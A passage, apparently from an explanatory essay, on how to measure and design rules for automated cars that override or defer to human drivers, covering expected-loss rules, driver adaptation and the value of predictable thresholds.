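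Developers can run the trials in a simulator or count near-misses instead. However, simulated drivers may not have the hidden knowledge that makes human intentions valuable, and a near-miss can follow a good takeover as well as a bad one. The expected-loss rule needs less data because the car doesn't have to experiment. It requires only recordings of what the human and the system would each have done, and a way to establish whether there was a hazard. False alarms are common enough to measure well, but missed hazards are harder to measure, especially when they are split by light and traffic conditions.

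The rates come from how drivers behaved before the rule existed, and the rule may change that behaviour. If the car brakes whenever the driver or the system would, drivers may start to rely on the system and watch the road less. In the first example, the rule stops being better than the system alone once the human's detection rate falls from 90% to about 64%.

Drivers may also adapt to the system in a way that reverses what their steering means. If Doc discovers that Rob always turns the other way, he may steer left when he wants to go right. Rob will then turn right, as Doc wanted, and the crash risk will return to 31%. Milli and colleagues point out that methods for inferring preferences usually assume that people act without awareness of the robot. Some later models treat the human and the robot as players in a cooperative game, but a driver may take months to learn how a car responds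 and may have to relearn it after an update.

Predictability therefore has some value of its own. A rule that changes with every small shift in the estimated odds might have the lowest loss on recorded data but leave drivers unsure whether the brake pedal will work. A manufacturer could instead use a few thresholds tied to conditions the driver can recognise, then measure the error rates again after people have driven with these thresholds for several months.
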